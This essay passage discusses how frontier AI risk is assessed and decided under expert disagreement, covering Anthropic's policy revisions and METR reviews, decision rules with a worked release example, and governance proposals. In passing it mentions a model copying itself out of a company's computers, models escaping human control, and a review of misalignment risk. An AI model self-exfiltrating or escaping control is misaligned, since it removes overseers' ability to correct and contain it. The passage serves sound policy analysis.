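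A company can also weaken its own accountability by changing the thresholds it uses to rate risk. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026 and revised its threshold for automated research during that time. Some revisions are sensible, because early thresholds were often badly defined. But Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. It is easier to hold a developer to its ratings if the definitions stay the same between editions, or if the developer reports results under both the old and new definitions.

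The case against developers rating their own risks is that they have a large stake in the answer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, make the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, and Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that it warned investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. A high rating could delay a product, alarm customers or invite regulation, and those consequences can influence an assessment even if nobody acts dishonestly. In the February survey, worrying answers prompted a conversation, but reassuring ones were counted without being examined.

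But Anthropic has also published information that makes it look bad, including the filter gap, its process errors and the incident its first search had missed. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the exercise but now thinks it valuable for that reason. A company trying only to reassure people would have left these disclosures out, so they are better evidence of candour than the ratings.

Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. It also says they should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for their income. These rules are useful, but Anthropic still controls much of what reviewers can tell the public. It could have vetoed both METR's review of the February assessment and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes,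 2026), a fairly light review from October that relied only on the company's internal version. It neither blocked nor redacted either review.

For the study of acceleration, METR had much better access and sole control of its conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has merit, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risk under study. But the public still can't examine the argument behind the verdict. Having METR's verdict instead of Anthropic's is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

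In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full study, which would let officials read the redacted evidence without revealing it to rival companies. The EU's AI Office already receives more of the developer's reasoning than the public does, but the developer still sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

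## How to decide when the assessment gives no single answer

The main objection to maps of disagreement is that they don't tell the decision-maker how to choose. A minister may read that an AI model has a 0.1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe on one set of assumptions and a 5 per cent risk on another, but must still allow or stop its release. In *Keep it complex*, Stirling replies that advisers can supply the differing views along with decision rules, which are stated ways of choosing among options. Some of these rules work without an agreed probability.

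### Four decision rules

The *expected value* rule, which suits the road engineer's decision about the roundabout, picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. If experts disagree about the probabilities, the decision-maker has to weight each view, which raises the same difficulties as pooling forecasts of AI catastrophe.

The *best worst case* rule needs no weights. The analyst works out how each option would do under the view least favourable to it and picks the option whose worst result is best.

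*Regret* is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have under the same assumptions. Someone following the *smallest maximum regret* rule finds each option's largest possible regret and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

*Robust decision making* means looking for an option that does acceptably under many assumptions, even if it is the best under none. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts it with "predict-then-act" planning, which can end in gridlock because people must agree on a forecast before they can agree on a plan. In robust decision making, analysts test each plan against hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method, and water agencies in the American West have used it to plan for a drier climate.

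### A worked example

Suppose a company can release a new AI model to everyone, release it to vetted customers only, or delay. Full release is worth 10, restricted release 7 and delay 0. A catastrophe would cost 1,000. Some experts put the probability of catastrophe under full release at 0.1 per cent and others put it at 5 per cent. All of them think the restrictions would cut that probability tenfold. The expected result of each option is its benefit minus the probability of catastrophe times 1,000, so for full release it is:

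10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 9 on the low estimate

10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40 on the high estimate

| Option | Low estimate | High estimate | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 9 | −40 | −40 | 42 |
| Restricted release | 6.9 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Restricted release has the best worst-case result and the smallest maximum regret. It also has the highest expected value if the two views get equal weight, at about 4.5 against −15.5 for full release. Full release would have a higher expected value only if the high estimate got less than 5 per cent of the weight. If the company requires that an option not lose money on either view, restricted release passes and does better than delay on both. The company can therefore decide even though its experts still disagree by a factor of 50.

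The result depends heavily on the experts being right about the restrictions. If the restrictions only halve the probability, restricted release yields 6.5 on the low estimate and −18 on the high one. Its largest regret rises to 18, compared with 9 for delay, so delay is now the best choice under both the worst-case and regret rules.

| Restrictions cut the risk | Expected value, equal weights | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret |
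|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Fivefold | Restrict | Delay | Restrict |
| By half | Delay | Delay | Delay |

The worst-case rule favours restricted release only if the restrictions cut the risk more than about sevenfold. The company can therefore leave the argument between 0.1 and 5 per cent open and pay outsiders to try to break the restrictions. Britain's nuclear waste committee learned something similar from its sensitivity tests, which showed how much weight flexibility would need for storage to rank above burial.

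### Where the rules fail

With a fivefold cut, restricted release yields −3 on the high estimate, so the worst-case rule rejects it. The regret rule accepts it because delay would give up 9 on the low estimate. The evidence doesn't show which rule is right. A company that picks its rule after seeing the table can often get the answer it wanted, so it should choose the rule beforehand.

The worst-case and regret rules also give the most extreme view on the map much more influence than averaging would. If one expert puts the probability under full release at 50 per cent, restricted release yields −43 on that view even if it cuts that probability tenfold, and both rules pick delay. Whoever decides which experts are credible enough to include may therefore decide the outcome.

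The worst-case rule also depends on what counts as a "case". The table treats each view as a case and gives the worst expected result on either one. If each possible outcome is a case instead, the worst is a catastrophe, which would leave full release at −990, restricted release at −993 and delay at 0. The rule then picks delay even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion.

Some versions of the precautionary principle have this problem. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, contrasts them with the weaker version in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Few people dispute the Rio version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions resemble the worst-case rule. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved that some precisely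 stated versions of the principle are inconsistent with other criteria for good decisions, and Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the proof to situations where nobody has firm probabilities.

Delay can be dangerous too. *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology* quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's complaint that, because there are risks on all sides, the precautionary principle "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between". Suppose delay gives a careless rival a 1 in 5 chance of taking the market with an equally dangerous model and no restrictions, and that a restricted release would keep the rival out. On the high estimate, delay then yields:

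−0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = −10

That is worse than the −3 for restricted release with a fivefold cut, so the worst-case rule now favors restricted release over delay. Companies have an interest in believing that their rivals are careless, so a regulator should ask for evidence for the 1 in 5 figure.

Delay can also provide information. Suppose the restrictions only halve the risk, but another year of testing would show which estimate is right. After that year, the company could release the model fully if the low estimate was right, for a result of 9, and otherwise keep waiting. If the two estimates are equally likely to be right, this plan is worth 4.5 minus the loss from waiting a year, while restricted release now is worth about −6.

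No decision rule can account for an outcome that nobody has listed. *Dark Speculation* divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing more scenarios moves some events out of the third group but cannot show how many remain there. Robust decision making has the same weakness, because the hundreds of futures it simulates may all omit the same outcome. This limit strengthens the case for reversible options, such as running a model only on the company's own servers, even when a rule scores them slightly lower.

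### Whether advisers can keep values out

Putting the cost of a catastrophe at 1,000 rather than 100,000 is plainly a value judgement, and a minister can make it. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements much earlier, when they decide what the evidence shows. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, sets out the argument as a series of numbered premises. In outline, it runs:

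1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide whether it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. A sensible inspector wants far better evidence before passing the drug.

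Suppose testers ask an AI model 100 times to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 3 per cent, it would still fail all 100 times in about 1 in 20 such tests, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With this much evidence, testers could reasonably write that a model "cannot" compose a sonnet, but they should hesitate to write that it cannot help to make a weapon, because being wrong about that could do far more harm.

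The philosopher Gregor Betz replied to this line of argument in 2013 that advisers do not have to accept or reject such a blunt claim, because they can hedge it until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* describes the hedges Betz has in mind, which include weakening a claim, making it conditional on an assumption, and giving several interpretations of ambiguous data. The testers could write that the model failed 100 times out of 100, and that a model with a 3 per cent success rate would fail all 100 times in about 1 test out of 20. People can accept that statement whatever they think about weapons. If Betz is right, a map of disagreement can keep advisers' values out of the advice, because it consists largely of conditional statements.

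Katie Steele had already argued against this kind of solution in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012). She maintains that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. For example, on the climate panel's scale, "unlikely" means a chance below 33 per cent and "about as likely as not" means a chance of 33 to 66 per cent. An adviser whose estimate is between 25 and 40 per cent has to choose a phrase, and it would be natural to consider which mistake would do more harm.

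Betz could answer that the adviser should print "25 to 40 per cent". That is good advice and deals with much of the problem, but the adviser still has to decide whether those limits are accurate enough and whether they belong in a two-page summary. The UN's AI panel made a similar decision when it left out of its summary that many experts find a catastrophic loss of control implausible.

Steele also argues that scientists contribute to policy in less straightforward ways than Rudner's account suggests. In practice they often help decide which options to compare. In the example, someone had to think of restricted release before anyone could calculate its value. If the company had listed only release and delay, every rule would have picked delay.

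Hedging therefore removes some value judgements from advice and makes others easier to see, but it can't remove them all. Not every claim needs a hedge. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends hedging where the unhedged claim depends on standards of evaluation that people do not widely share. On that test, an adviser can say without a hedge that coal harms health more than wind power does, but should hedge the claim that a model's risk is "very low".

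### What Arrow's theorem does and does not show

Stirling relies on Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always meet certain reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five, under which a method must:

- work for every possible set of individual rankings
- always produce an overall ranking, and never go round in a circle
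- rank A above B if everybody does
- not let one person's preferences always decide
- rank A against B using only people's preferences between those two

The theorem supports Stirling's statement that nothing guarantees a unique answer, but a given group of experts may still reach one. The theorem also has no bearing on how good their evidence is.

The theorem also assumes that people supply only rankings. Suppose three advisers grade the options for the AI model instead.

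| | Full release | Restricted release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| Second adviser | Poor | Excellent | Acceptable |
| Third adviser | Acceptable | Poor | Good |
| Middle grade | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

If these opinions are treated as rankings, the majority preferences run in a circle and no option wins, but restricted release has the highest median grade. Ranking options by median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and Arrow said in a 2012 interview that voting by grades "changes the nature of voting". However, the advisers must mean the same thing by "good". If their standards differ enough, the grades contain no more information than the rankings, and a similar impossibility theorem applies.

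An assessment can also reach a single answer by using information about how much people stand to gain or lose, provided that one person's gain can be compared with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner who ranks options by how good they are for society may need this information, even if a vote-counter does not. Expert assessment is closer to the planner's task. The participants who mapped GM crops gave scores as well as rankings, so Arrow's theorem does not by itself rule out combining their answers. A stronger objection to combining them is that nobody had shown that a score of 68 from one participant meant the same as a 68 from another.

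The theorem is also no obstacle if people's preferences fit a simple pattern. Suppose the options lie along a line, from most to least cautious, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. Interest rates lie along such a line, which helps the Bank of England's rate-setting committee reach decisions.

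### How the Bank of England decides

The Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, each with one vote. In August 2025, four of them voted to keep the interest rate at 4.25 per cent, four to cut it by a quarter of a point, and one to cut it by half a point. No option had a majority, so for the first time the committee voted again. The member who had voted for the half-point cut switched to a quarter of a point, which won five to four. If the nine members are ordered by the size of the cut they first voted for, the fifth wanted a quarter of a point, so the committee chose the option that wins under Black's theorem.

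When an earlier set of the committee's minutes showed a split over whether to raise rates from 0.5 per cent, Spencer Dale, then the Bank's chief economist, called continuing debate healthy and necessary. The Birmingham Post quotes him as saying that "reasonable people will differ" when a decision is so finely balanced.

Outsiders can easily misread a split vote as a sign of doubt. Dow, Klaes and Montagnoli (2009) studied how the committee makes decisions and questioned the usual assumption that diverse opinions go with uncertainty. They distinguish a committee whose members are confident but disagree from one whose members agree that the outlook is unclear, and suggest that this difference affects how likely the committee is to do nothing. Nine confident people may therefore split five to four, while a unanimous vote to wait may mean that none of the nine knows what to expect. Readers can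 use the published reasons to tell these cases apart.

The committee also publishes its uncertainty about the economy. For many years it used fan charts, whose shaded bands widen into the future to show the range of likely inflation. The Bank of England's *Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Policy Making* discusses how to stop readers from focusing on only one or two features of such a forecast. In a 2024 review for the Bank, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended replacing the fan charts with alternative scenarios. Scenarios are closer to a map of uncertainty because each one comes with its assumptions.

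The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has a much easier job than an AI regulator because the government sets its target of 2 per cent inflation, and its members argue mostly about how to reach it. Parliament has set no comparable figure for acceptable catastrophic risk from AI. If nine members voted on whether to allow an AI model's release, they would be voting on both the evidence and the number of expected deaths to tolerate, and a five-to-four result would not show which of the two had divided them.

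### How people respond to published disagreement

Officials may take in a map of disagreement better than a summary. At the 2015 climate conference in Paris, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked policymakers and negotiators how much the world would warm by 2100, showed them forecasts from climate models, and asked again. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs, but their estimates moved further towards the forecasts when they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range. The format made no difference to a comparison group of European business students. This is evidence that officials can take in more than a single figure, though the experiment measured beliefs rather than decisions, and disagreement among a dozen experts is more confusing than a dozen climate models.

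The public does not seem to lose much trust when shown a range. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Telling people about the uncertainty in a figure reduced their trust only slightly, and most of the reduction came from describing the uncertainty in words rather than giving a numerical range.

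An adviser who publishes named dissent will probably lose more support than one who publishes a range. The psychologist Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people generally prefer two sources who agree on a vague estimate to two who give precise but conflicting estimates. In an American survey experiment from 2014, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists lowered support for environmental policy. Lower support is not necessarily a mistake, since learning that experts disagree is a reason to be less confident.

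Uncertainty can also stop groups from cooperating. Mengesha cites experiments in which players share the cost of avoiding a catastrophic threshold, and reports that cooperation collapses when the threshold's location or its consequences are uncertain. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found a narrower effect in a 2012 experiment of this kind. Players still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

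AI developers don't know how capable a model must be to escape human control, so they are much like the players who didn't know where the threshold was. An honest range of estimates for that level could serve a single regulator well, but ten competing companies could still use it as an excuse to go a little further. The regulator can publish the range and also set one enforceable limit within it, so that the companies know where they must stop.

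### Doubt as a tactic

Some people publicize doubt to prevent action. "Doubt is our product", a tobacco company executive wrote in a 1969 memo about the evidence on smoking. *Uncertainty Can't Be an Excuse for Climate Inaction, Researchers Argue* (Inside Climate News, 2016) reported on an essay about "neoskeptics", people and companies who use the remaining uncertainties in climate science to stall policy. Such people could quote an official map of disagreement to argue for delay.

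Honest scientists can have the same effect without meaning to. In *Using Science to Address Inaction, Not Just Uncertainty*, Andrew Rosenberg (2013) draws on his experience as a regulator of American fisheries. Counts of an endangered species are usually poor, but failing to protect it can lead to its extinction. Rosenberg thinks that scientists should never hide uncertainty, but that discussing it at length doesn't help people decide what to do. He thinks scientists should explain the likely consequences of acting and of not acting.

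Rosenberg's advice is a good standard for maps of disagreement. A minister told only that experts' estimates range from 0.1 to 5 per cent may be tempted to wait for better data. A table of results for each option under each estimate shows what would be lost by waiting. The table is also harder to exploit, because anyone who raises a doubt has to say which figure it changes and by how much.

The burden of proof, on which AI developers already differ, also matters here. A company gains from doubt if a regulator has to prove its model dangerous, but not if the company has to show the model is safe. If officials settle the burden of proof before the assessment begins, the company has less to gain from manufacturing doubt, though a rival might then want to spread doubts about the company's safeguards.

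### Recent proposals for AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems by cause. Some persist because scientists disagree, some because AI developers' practices clash with established risk management, and some because organisations fail to do what everyone agrees they should. Mapping disagreement can help with the scientific disputes, but it will not fix a company's failure to write down how people might misuse its model.

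Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry", which would let organisations plan together without agreeing on probabilities. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but cannot improve itself. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

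In the worked example, the company could release the model to vetted customers and file a promise to withdraw it if outside testers found that the restrictions cut the risk by less than a factor of seven. Experts who estimate 0.1 per cent and experts who estimate 5 per cent could both support that promise. Mengesha concedes that companies tend to resist fixed triggers because they lose flexibility. Triggers can also weaken safeguards. Mengesha points out that Anthropic has allowed for lower safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

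Decision-makers may not understand the assessments they read. To address this, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who approves a frontier AI system sign a statement that they understand enough to make the decision. They would also have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The statement would list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

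Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code, and on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Looking for weak points in the understanding led them to change the robotics company's design as well as its paperwork. They also devised tests for the decision-makers but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows how many executives or ministers would pass.
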